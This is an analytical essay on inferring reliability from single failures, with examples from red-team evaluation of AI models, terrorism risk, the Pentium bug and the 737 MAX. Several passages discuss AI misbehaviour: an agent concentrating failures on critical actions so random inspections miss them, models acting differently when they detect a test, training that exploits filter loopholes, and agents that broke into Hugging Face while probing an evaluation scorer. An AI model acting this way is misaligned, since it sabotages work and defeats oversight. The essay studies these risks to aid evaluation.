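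Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the formula. If P is the probability that the system has no faults and q is its failure probability per demand if it does have faults, then:

chance of surviving n demands = P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

If P = 90% and a faulty version would fail on average once in 1,000 demands, a faulty version has about a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000 demands without failing. The total probability of no failures in 10,000 demands is therefore almost exactly 90%.

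Suppose the system handles its first 3,000 demands correctly. A faulty version would have had about a 5% chance of doing that, so by Bayes' rule the probability of no faults rises to about 99.5%, and so does the chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands. Then the system fails on the 3,001st. A system without faults cannot fail, so the probability of no faults drops to zero, leaving only the possibility of a system that fails once in 1,000 demands. Unless someone repairs it, its chance of surviving the next 10,000 is about 0.005%.

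The evidence is almost the same as in the company's test, where one failure in 3,000 trials raised the limit on the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.16%. The difference is in what people believed beforehand. The company had assumed some failure rate all along, while the assessor of the 10,000-demand system was relying almost entirely on the system having no faults. Further demands without a failure wouldn't restore that assessor's confidence.

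This collapse probably threatens machine-learning systems less, because few people would claim that such a system has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats a reactor's protection software as possibly free of faults, but not a driverless car's software, which relies on imperfect machine learning. In an AI system, the collapse threatens the simple components around the model, such as a few lines of code that deny the model network access.

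Rushby and colleagues hypothesized that aviation regulators already reason this way without stating it, and proposed experiments to test the idea. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Regulators cannot show that it will survive its whole service life. But they can justify the first six months with a small fleet by combining the test flights with a high probability that the aircraft has no serious faults. If those months pass without a failure, the added experience justifies the next six months with a larger fleet.

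### Assuming the worst about what is unknown

The failure rate of one in 1,000 for a faulty version was invented. A real assessor seldom knows how often a faulty system would fail, and the prediction can depend heavily on the rate they guess. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way round this problem, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. They then consider every prior distribution that fits those beliefs, where a prior distribution is a way of spreading probability over the possible failure rates before the test, and use the one that gives the worst prediction after the test.

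Strigini and Povyakalo apply it to an assessor who states only the probability that a system has no faults. The worst case is a failure rate low enough for faults to have escaped the tests but high enough to cause trouble later. If a faulty system failed almost every time, a single success would practically rule out faults, and if it almost never failed, the faults would hardly matter. For an assessor who starts with a 90% probability of no faults and sees the system handle 1,000 demands without failure, the worst-case rate is about 0.07% per demand, which leaves a 97% chance of handling another 1,000 without failure. For an assessor who starts at 50%, that chance is about 83%.

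After one failure, however, the same method puts the chance of survival at zero, no matter how many successes came before. The failure rules out a system without faults, and the assessor has said nothing about how bad a faulty one might be, so in the worst case it fails almost every time. The earlier successes don't help because the worst prior puts all of the remaining probability on a single failure rate, so they can't shift any of it to a lower one. Salako and Muhammad think it would be a mistake to call this result too conservative. To avoid a result of zero, the assessor has to supply evidence that the system is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

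Their 2025 paper gives the general solution for any number of failures. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into at least three ranges and assigns a probability to each. In their main example, the goal is again a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. One assessor starts by believing that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The others specify only the probabilities that this belief gives to three ranges: below one in a million, from one in a million to an upper boundary, and above that boundary.

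| Failures seen | Full prior | Three ranges, boundary at 1 in 10,000 | Three ranges, boundary at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 demands | 46,861 demands | 40,440 demands |
| 1 | 9,229 demands | 52,320 demands | 62,567 demands |
| 2 | 13,855 demands | 75,760 demands | 86,230 demands |

With no failures, the cautious assessors need about nine or ten times as many demands as the assessor with the full prior. The first failure increases the total number of demands they need by 12% if they put the boundary at one in 10,000, and by 55% if they put it at one in 100,000.

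If the boundary is higher than about 0.022%, no number of successes after a failure is enough to show that the system meets the goal. Even an endless run of successes can only show that the failure rate is no higher than the boundary, and a system failing at that rate would miss the goal.

The most conservative prior for one question may not be the most conservative for another. For example, an assessor who thinks that a faulty system would fail nearly every time sounds pessimistic, but after a single success that assessor will be almost certain that the system has no faults.

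### When one harmful answer favours the safer model

AI testers often want to decide which of two possibilities is true, such as that a new model is as risky as the old one or that it is only half as risky. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test can help them decide. The paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and the calculations use assumed harm rates, not rates measured on particular models.

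Suppose a riskier model would give harmful answers to a share p of the test prompts and a safer one to a share rp, where r = 0.5 means half the rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one. For n independent prompts it is:

- no harmful answers: [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))
- one harmful answer: (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ (1/r) × e^(−np(1 − r))

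A clean test favours the safer hypothesis by a factor of e^(np(1 − r)). At low rates, a harmful answer favours the riskier one by (1/r) × e^(−np(1 − r)). The two results carry equal evidence when these factors are equal, which happens at:

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and r = 0.5, this gives 0.693/520, or about 0.133%. Solving the equation without the approximations gives the same figure to three digits. A clean test is stronger evidence than a harmful answer if the riskier model's rate is above 0.133%, and weaker evidence if the rate is below it.

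| Rate if riskier (half that if safer) | A clean test favours | One harmful answer favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | the safer, by 13.7 | the safer, by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | the safer, by 3.7 | the safer, by 1.8 |
| 0.1% | the safer, by 1.3 | the riskier, by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | the safer, by 1.03 | the riskier, by 1.95 |

One harmful answer can favour the safer hypothesis because the tester has also seen 519 successes. If the riskier model's failure rate is 1%, it would give about five harmful answers in 520, and the safer one would give between two and three. The chance of exactly one is about 3% for the riskier model and 19% for the safer one. One failure favours the safer model only when the riskier model's rate is above about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate.

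The harmful answer is still worse news than a clean test, because replacing one success with one failure always multiplies the odds in favour of the riskier hypothesis by about 1/r, which is two here. If the safer hypothesis is a failure rate a hundred times lower than the riskier one, the factor is about 100. If the safer hypothesis is no faults at all, r is zero and the factor has no limit, which is why one failure destroyed the case for the system that was supposed to have no faults. How much a single failure matters therefore depends largely on how low the failure rate is under the safer hypothesis.

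The table also shows that a clean test is weak evidence when the harm is rare. If the riskier model's failure rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds in favour of the safer model. Kaur argues that for such harms developers should stop asking for bigger sets of prompts and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Whether a model can produce a certain output at all is a separate question from how often it does. A clean test is almost no evidence that it can't, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually pass too. A reproduced failure is much stronger evidence. If the testing procedure would wrongly report such an output 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of the model being capable. For practical purposes, that is enough to conclude that the model can produce the output, which is often what people who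 take the worst-case reading want to know.

### Independent trials from the conditions of use

Nearly all of this arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions in which people will use the system, and neither assumption is easy to satisfy.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between prompts that share a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The crossing rate would then rise from 0.13% to roughly 0.45%. Kaur counts a hundred messages from a human tester, each adapted to the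 last reply, as one trial.

Testers also have to say whether they are counting prompts or answers. For its Claude 2 model, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

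If an assessor suspects that the trials are correlated, a long run of successes can become a reason for doubt. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first and then falls, because the tests may be too easy or the testers may be missing failures. In some of their cases, a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would. An isolated failure rules out the possibility that every test repeats the previous result.

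The second assumption is that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions from users of a chat service. By two measures of wording and meaning, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions, so they match ordinary traffic poorly. They may resemble attackers' requests more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests to use for comparison.

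A test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in real use unless there is some link between the test and that use, because the failures may all lie among requests that the testers rarely sampled. Someone who chooses requests because they make the filter fail is deliberately breaking that link.

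## Deciding whether a failure is strategic

A system that rarely fails can still do serious damage if something chooses when it fails. Suppose an AI agent carries out 1,000,000 actions on a company's computers and fails on 100 of them, a rate of 0.01%. Fifty of the actions are critical, such as restoring the only backup of a customer database, and a failure on any of the others does little harm.

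If 100 failures fall at random among 1,000,000 actions, 50 of which are critical, the expected number of critical actions that fail is 100 × 50/1,000,000 = 0.005, so the chance that any critical action fails is about 0.5%. If a person or the agent itself chooses where the failures fall, all 50 critical actions can fail, which is 10,000 times as many at the same failure rate. An agent that failed only on the 50 critical actions would do as much serious damage with half the failure rate.

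Random checks are unlikely to reveal the difference. Inspectors who check 3,000 actions have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in either case, and about a 14% chance of checking any critical action. Checking all 50 critical actions would work better, but only if the company knows in advance which ones are critical and the agent behaves the same way under inspection.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

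People sometimes assume the worst about AI systems without assuming that something is choosing the failures. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research separates several reasons for worst-case thinking that he believes researchers often confuse. He wrote the essay after noticing that he had confused two of them himself.

One reason is that something is optimising against the developer. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the proposed actions of an AI system that wants to do harm. Harmful actions that the checkers would miss may be a tiny share of all possible actions, but the system could still find one because it isn't picking at random. To answer this argument, a critic has to show that nothing is selecting for such actions, that none exist, or that they are too hard for the system to find.

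A failure can also be likely because most of the possible outcomes happen to be bad. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training has more ways to produce a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals than one that really shares them. If most of the models that training could produce are deceptive, it may well produce one of them even though it isn't aimed at doing so. If half of the possible models were safe, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

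A single counterexample comes close to refuting a safety method if an adversary can find the weakness and use it again. If failures happen only by chance, the counterexample shows that a bad outcome is possible, but the developer still has to ask how common such outcomes are.

Both situations can arise in the same project, one after the other. Suppose that one training run in 1,000 produces a model that works against its developer, and that such a model always gets past the developer's safety test. Closing half of the gaps in the test would barely help, because the model would use the other half. But changing training to make such models ten times rarer would cut the risk to a tenth.

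Shlegeris also describes people who assume the worst because they want a general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is seldom true, but a scheme that works under that assumption also works in easier cases. Similarly, some alignment researchers want an alternative to inspecting a model's internal workings, so they design training methods meant to work even if nobody can inspect them. A model that defeats such a method refutes it as a stand-alone alternative, but a developer who can inspect models might still catch that model.

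His other reasons give a single counterexample much less weight:

- Researchers may work on bad scenarios because that is where their work makes the most difference. On one simple model, extra progress helps most when the odds of success are about even, so people who think disaster unlikely should prepare for worse conditions than they expect. This is advice about where to work and no evidence about how likely the bad scenario is.
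- Many unlikely things may all have to go right. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is likely to infiltrate the team that labels an AI system's training data, but he thinks there may be 100 scenarios as plausible as that one. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 39%. A counterexample then adds one item to a long list.
- People tend to be too optimistic about their plans, as Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt points out. That is a reason for less confidence in every safety method, whether or not anyone has found a counterexample to it.

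One counterexample settles how safe a system is in use only when an adversary is involved. It can also settle a research claim when researchers are looking for a general solution.

### The same dispute over terrorism

Terrorism analysts have long argued about whether methods for estimating accidents also work for attacks. In *Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) calculated how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites. The defender should concentrate the money where it has the greatest effect if the threat is chance, but spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic opponent. The common practice of dividing money proportionally is not the best policy in either case.

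An invented example with the chemistry filter shows why. Suppose the filter has three weak spots, and a failure does 100 points of harm in long conversations, 90 in foreign languages and 80 in pictures. Of the accidental failures, 50% occur in long conversations, 30% in foreign languages and 20% in pictures. The company has 30 days of engineering time, and each day reduces the harm from a failure in one of these places by one point.

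| How the company spends 30 days | Average cost of an accidental failure | Cost if an attacker picks the weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 on long conversations | 78 | 90 |
| 20 on long conversations, 10 on foreign languages | 80 | 80 |

Spending everything on long conversations is better against accidents, but an attacker would simply switch to foreign languages.

The argument became heated after the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished assessing, in 2006, the risk of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. Its analysts adapted a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. They described an attack as a sequence of 17 stages and asked experts for the probability of each possible outcome, including the terrorists' own choices.

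In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised this approach in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of its report. The committee argued that the analysis should produce the probabilities of terrorists' decisions rather than take them from experts as inputs. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the assessment would count more deaths per attack but would not change the probability that terrorists would choose that agent. The committee also considered fixed probabilities unsuitable when terrorists can watch the country's defences and react.

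Another chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, offers models in which the attacker sees the defences and then chooses the most damaging attack. The committee concedes that this assumption is very conservative but thinks that good managers should protect against the worst attack. If the terrorists want something other than maximum deaths, fewer people will die than the models predict.

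*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an analogy. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choice of the World Trade Center and of aeroplanes as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This analogy is weaker than it seems, because a low probability for one plot is reasonable if there are thousands of possible plots and the analyst adds up their risks. The mistake is to keep the same probabilities after the defences change, because attackers will move to whichever plots still work.

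In a reply to a draft of the committee's report, DHS (2008) said its experts had already considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning when estimating the probabilities. It also objected that the committee's models amounted to worst-case planning against attackers who always know which choices will do the most harm. DHS said that even the US government, after a decade of work on such predictions, could not always tell which choices those were. It thought the models would have to use the damage that terrorists expect, which may be quite different from the damage they would cause.

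This is a good objection, and it applies to the chemistry filter too. An attacker can see at once whether the filter has let an answer through, but a novice may be unable to tell whether the chemistry is right. The company should therefore assume that attackers will find the gaps in the filter, but it need not assume that they will pick the most harmful answers.

Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had reviewed the literature for the department. In 2010 they and their colleagues published a fuller defence, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. As a first indicator of risk, they multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage if it does. They see no fundamental difference between estimating these probabilities and estimating those of a natural disaster, because both estimates depend on what the analyst currently knows.

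Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that terrorists act on what they themselves know. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they are probably too difficult, and carries out the third. Because the experts ranked the top two attacks as most likely, those attacks now have no chance of happening.

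Their main example works even if the experts' estimates stay secret. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. On these figures, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should defend only against B.

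But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and otherwise the attacker will try A. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. If the attacker can learn nothing in advance, defending only against B is better, because it saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for defending against both.

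Ezell and his colleagues could accept all this arithmetic, because the 60% and 40% are still probabilities, and an analyst who knew about the attacker's research could have worked them out. Brown and Cox agree that such modelling is possible. For a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn, they recommend considering every set of probabilities that fits the known facts and choosing the defence whose highest expected loss is lowest. The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. An analyst can use probabilities for a strategic opponent, but has to recalculate them whenever the defence or the opponent's information changes.

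Past success rates can mislead for the same reason. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two types of attack by two groups of attackers:

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the skilled attackers usually choose it, so a defender who has only the totals would protect against type A. If better defences against type A made everyone switch to type B, and each group kept its current success rate with type B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. A company that ranks jailbreaks by their past success rates could make the same mistake.

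### Three questions to ask about a failure

The terrorism analysts knew they were dealing with people. Someone who finds a failure in an AI system may not know whether the failure was strategic, but can look for signs that it was.

A failure is more likely to be strategic if it returns in a new form after the method changes. Suppose 40 disguised requests a week get past a company's chemistry filter, and the company repairs the filter to catch that disguise. If students were causing the failures by accident, the number should fall and stay low. If attackers were causing them, the number might fall to five in the first week and return to 40 by the fourth, with new disguises and many of the same accounts.

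If failures move after a repair, that doesn't prove attackers are behind them, because a repair can introduce an unrelated fault. A new fault would probably affect accounts of all kinds, whereas attackers' failures should come mainly from accounts that had used the old disguise or that opened soon after the repair. A month without new failures doesn't prove the original failure was an accident either, since an attacker may be waiting. Brown and Cox describe a patient attacker who acts only when the chance of success is high enough.

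To find out whether more search effort raises success, the company can pay testers to look for ways past the filter, but it has to measure their success per attempt. If the filter lets through 0.1% of requests at random, enough attempts will produce a success, even though the last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. If instead the testers' success rate rises from 0.1% in their first 1,000 attempts to 20% in their last 1,000, they are learning how to beat the filter. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar jump in success rates against several defences when they replaced old attacks with adaptive ones.

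Such a result shows how much worse things could get if someone started choosing failures, not that anyone chose the original one. In *Optimization Amplifies*, Scott Garrabrant (2018) illustrates the effect with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number has about a 0.003% chance of being greater than 4. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of 1,000 numbers is greater than 4 about 3% of the time, the largest of 10,000 about 27%, and the largest of 100,000 about 96%. The chance rises because the largest is picked from more numbers, while the distribution stays the same.

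One reader of Garrabrant's essay objected that search cannot find something that doesn't exist. If the testers' success rate stays flat as they work harder, there may be little for an attacker to find, unless the testers lack the skill to find it.

One way to judge whether a failure is strategic is to check whether its rate differs when the system can tell that it is being tested. In the best-known case, which did not involve AI, American regulators accused Volkswagen in 2015 of selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only then. People at the company had made this choice and built it into the software, so the strategy was theirs rather than the engine's.

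For the chemistry model, testers could take 2,000 dangerous requests in the format of a well-known safety test and reword them to look like ordinary traffic. Suppose the model gives two harmful answers to the originals and twelve to the reworded versions. If the format made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear only about 1.3% of the time.

The gap could still have an innocent explanation, since the developer may have trained the model on so many requests in the test's format that it refuses almost anything written that way. Whatever the cause, the company can't use the test's failure rate to estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence, because a model that also recognised the reworded requests as a test would do equally well on both versions.

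### Loopholes that nobody intended

Some failures respond to a safety method even though no person or model intends harm. Suppose the chemistry company rewards its model during training for answers that users like and the filter allows. Training makes many small changes to the model and keeps those that raise the reward. If the filter wrongly allows answers written in a certain style, and users like those answers, training will tend to produce more of them. In this way, training finds the filter's mistakes much as an attacker would.

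This complicates Shlegeris's contrast between a hostile AI and the training process. He is right that training isn't trying to kill anyone, and it has no particular tendency to find the filter's gaps if the filter plays no part in the reward. But if the filter's output affects the reward, training does tend to find them, at least where they allow a higher reward. A single loophole found this way is therefore strong evidence that further training will find it again or find others like it.

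Garrabrant argues that any strong optimisation magnifies small errors, whether or not it is adversarial. In another of his examples, one person draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499, while another keeps the one furthest from 0.501. With ten numbers to choose from, this error of 0.002 in the target hardly matters, because the number kept is at the upper end about 51% of the time for the first target and 49% for the second. With 10,000 numbers, the first target almost always gives a number close to 1 and the second a number close to 0.

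An agent can also find loopholes while working, by trying different routes to its goal until one isn't blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If training did reinforce it, blocking only the route the agents used would leave the cause in place.

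Selection without intent is still different from an enemy, and Goodhart's law helps to show how. The law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest safety score. Each score is the version's true safety plus a measurement error, and both vary independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning score will be about 4.6 on average, but half of that is error, so the winner's true safety is only about 2.3. The developer has been too optimistic, yet has still chosen a much safer version than average. (The result could be much worse if the test occasionally made huge errors, because the winner might then owe nearly all of its score to one of them.)

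In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, someone who knows the measure exploits it for a different purpose. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of an AI system and releases the one with the highest score. An attacker who can inflate the score of one very unsafe version can get the developer to release it. The highest score is then no evidence of safety, even if the test works well on the other 999 versions.

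An enemy and an indifferent search also cause failures in different places. An enemy of the company with the million-action agent would aim for the 50 critical actions. An agent that uses a loophole whenever it can't finish a task honestly will fail on the hard tasks, whether or not they involve critical actions. Suppose 200 of the million actions belong to such tasks, ten of those 200 are critical, and all 100 failures fall at random among the 200. On average, they would hit 100 × 10/200 = 5 critical actions. That is a tenth of the 50 an enemy could hit, but 1,000 times the 0.005 expected if the failures fell at random among all million actions. To make this estimate for a real agent, the company would have to find out where loopholes would help the agent and how many of its critical actions are there.

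## Judging a single accidental failure

The failure-rate reading is usually better for judging an accident. If people keep using a system in the same way, the conditions that cause accidents should arise about as often next year as they did last year. Under the worst-case reading, we would have to reject all cars, aircraft and medicines, since every kind has sometimes failed.

Reliability engineers sometimes withdraw a product after a single accident, mostly when the accident reveals a flaw that every copy shares.

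### Random failures and systematic faults

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the standard's definition of a random hardware failure as one that happens at an unpredictable time because the hardware has degraded. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) explains that a systematic failure follows from a definite cause, and that engineers can eliminate it only by changing something such as the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. Ron Bell, who chaired a working group on such standards, gives specification and design errors as examples in the ILO Encyclopaedia.

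Suppose a factory has 1,000 identical pumps and one of them stops. If a bearing wore out, the factory can replace the pump and trust the other 999 about as much as before. But if the pump stopped because its software can't handle 29 February, the other 999 will stop that day too, and any replacement or backup pump of the same model will have the same fault. This is why exida's *Systematic failure* warns that simple redundancy cannot prevent such failures.

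According to a note in the standard, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures reasonably well but not the rate of systematic ones. Littlewood and Strigini are more willing to give software a failure probability, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. A systematic fault does cause failures at some rate in use, but that rate depends on how often the fault's triggering conditions arise, which can differ greatly between users. For example, a fault triggered only on 29 February will never affect a pump that runs only in summer.

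Most failures of AI models are systematic in this sense. A language model may fail on a prompt only some of the time, which looks random, but every copy has the same chance of failing on it. Using a second copy to check the first therefore gives less protection than using an independent checker.

### Two estimates for the Pentium bug

In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to make mistakes in division. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that a processor should get such results right to the last binary digit, but the Pentium's were occasionally much less accurate. IBM (1994) linked the errors to five bad entries in a table of values that the chip relied on. Every chip of the affected design had these bad entries and gave the same wrong answer to the same division.

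Nobody disputed that the fault existed, but Intel and IBM disagreed enormously about how often a spreadsheet user would meet it.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 9 million days | 24 days |

Intel published its result as 27,000 years, although nine million days is closer to 25,000.

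Intel assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely to appear in a division. IBM objected that people work with simple decimal numbers, such as prices. A computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so when it subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 it gets a number slightly below 3. In binary, that number contains a long string of ones, the pattern that made a divisor dangerous on the Pentium. In IBM's experiments with short decimal numbers, between one in 3,000 and one in 250 results had such a pattern. IBM settled on one in 1,000, and estimated that a dangerous divisor would give a wrong answer with one numerator in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives one error in 100 million divisions.

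That made each division 90 times as likely to go wrong as Intel had assumed. IBM also assumed that a user's computer did about 4,700 divisions a second for 15 minutes a day, which is 4,200 times Intel's daily figure. Together, the two assumptions account for a more than 370,000-fold difference between the two estimates.

IBM's estimate also has a weakness: it treats each division as a new random draw, but spreadsheets recalculate the same cells repeatedly. A user whose spreadsheet contains no pair of numbers that triggers the bug could recalculate it for years without an error, while a user with one such pair would get the error every time. IBM accepted that an individual might see far more errors than its average, or none. It also had a commercial interest, since it made a competing processor. Linley Gwennap, in the *Microprocessor Report*, confirmed that simple arithmetic in a common spreadsheet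 program could trigger the bug.

The errors were often small. In one of IBM's examples, a contractor calculating annual income would get $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67. In a statement reproduced by MathWorks, Intel told users of standard software that the flaw would not affect them and invited people doing complex mathematics, such as generating prime numbers, to call. Intel later offered replacements to everyone, and the affair cost it $475 million.

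One wrong division was enough to show that every chip of that design had the fault. To decide which users needed a new chip, Intel had to know what they calculated and how often, which it could not learn from its average for an imagined user.

### The risk model for the 737 MAX

A wrong assumption about users had much worse consequences after a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Like every MAX, the plane had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On the Lion Air flight the sensor was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

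Eight days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond. On 3 December, its staff estimated the risk that remained. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes their main inputs and results:

- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years.
- One flight crew in 100 would fail to respond properly if MCAS activated by mistake.
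- Without a change to MCAS, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive.

The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 a second MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157 people.

By the FAA's own figures, the fleet would probably get through the months before the fix without a crash, even though the projection of 15 crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground it. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, they complete 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes mean one in every 9,600. By March 2019, the fleet had 387 aircraft. In the eight months to July, a fleet of that size would complete about 258 aircraft-years, with roughly a 3% chance of a crash. If the fleet took decades to reach 4,800, the same 15 crashes would be spread over fewer aircraft-years, and the chance might be 5%.

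A chance of 3% to 5% was still high for a fault in an airliner. At 3,000 flying hours a year, 15 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years is about 35 per billion hours, and the often-quoted requirement is fewer than one. The design was therefore also unacceptable on the failure-rate reading. The FAA agreed that Boeing had to change MCAS, and its administrator later wrote that the agency had decided this by the time it issued the directive. The FAA treated one crash as enough to require a new design but not enough to stop flights while Boeing worked on it.

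The assumption about pilots made that second decision look much safer than it was. The analysts had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, amid confusing alarms. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called this assumption "tragically wrong", according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken longer than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing had not told the FAA.

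The accident record also pointed to a problem. On the day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had suffered the same failure with another crew, who landed safely. So by December 2018 one of the two flights known to have met the failure had crashed. If only one crew in 100 would fail, the chance of at least one crash in two flights was about 2%. After the Ethiopian crash it was two flights out of three, which had a chance of about 0.03%. (Crews may have recovered from other failures that nobody reported, which would make these chances less extreme.)

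If the estimate is the number of mistaken activations multiplied by the share of crews who fail, a failure rate of one crew in ten would mean about 150 crashes over the fleet's life and would raise the chance of a crash before July from about 3% to 24%. The FAA could have run this calculation in December, and the result would have been a strong reason to ground the aircraft.

The FAA told Roll Call that it had used the December analysis to validate its directive (*FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). But in February 2019 its head of aviation safety described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". That description made little sense for software that every MAX carried, though it might fit a worn-out part. After the second crash, the FAA carried out another analysis and grounded the fleet.

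The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommended building the FAA's method on fault trees, which trace how combinations of smaller failures can lead to an accident. A fault tree would help analysts see what else has to go wrong, but they would still need a realistic figure for the pilots.

### How many miles make a driverless car safe?

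Analysts of driverless cars have a different problem, because for years the cars had driven too few miles for anyone to estimate the rate of the worst accidents. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. As with the chemistry filter's test without failures, the distance needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

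That result assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they were better than human drivers if their true failure rate was 20% lower than the human rate. In the second calculation, they allowed a 5% chance of wrongly calling the cars better and a 20% chance of missing a real improvement.

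| What the test should show, in miles | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

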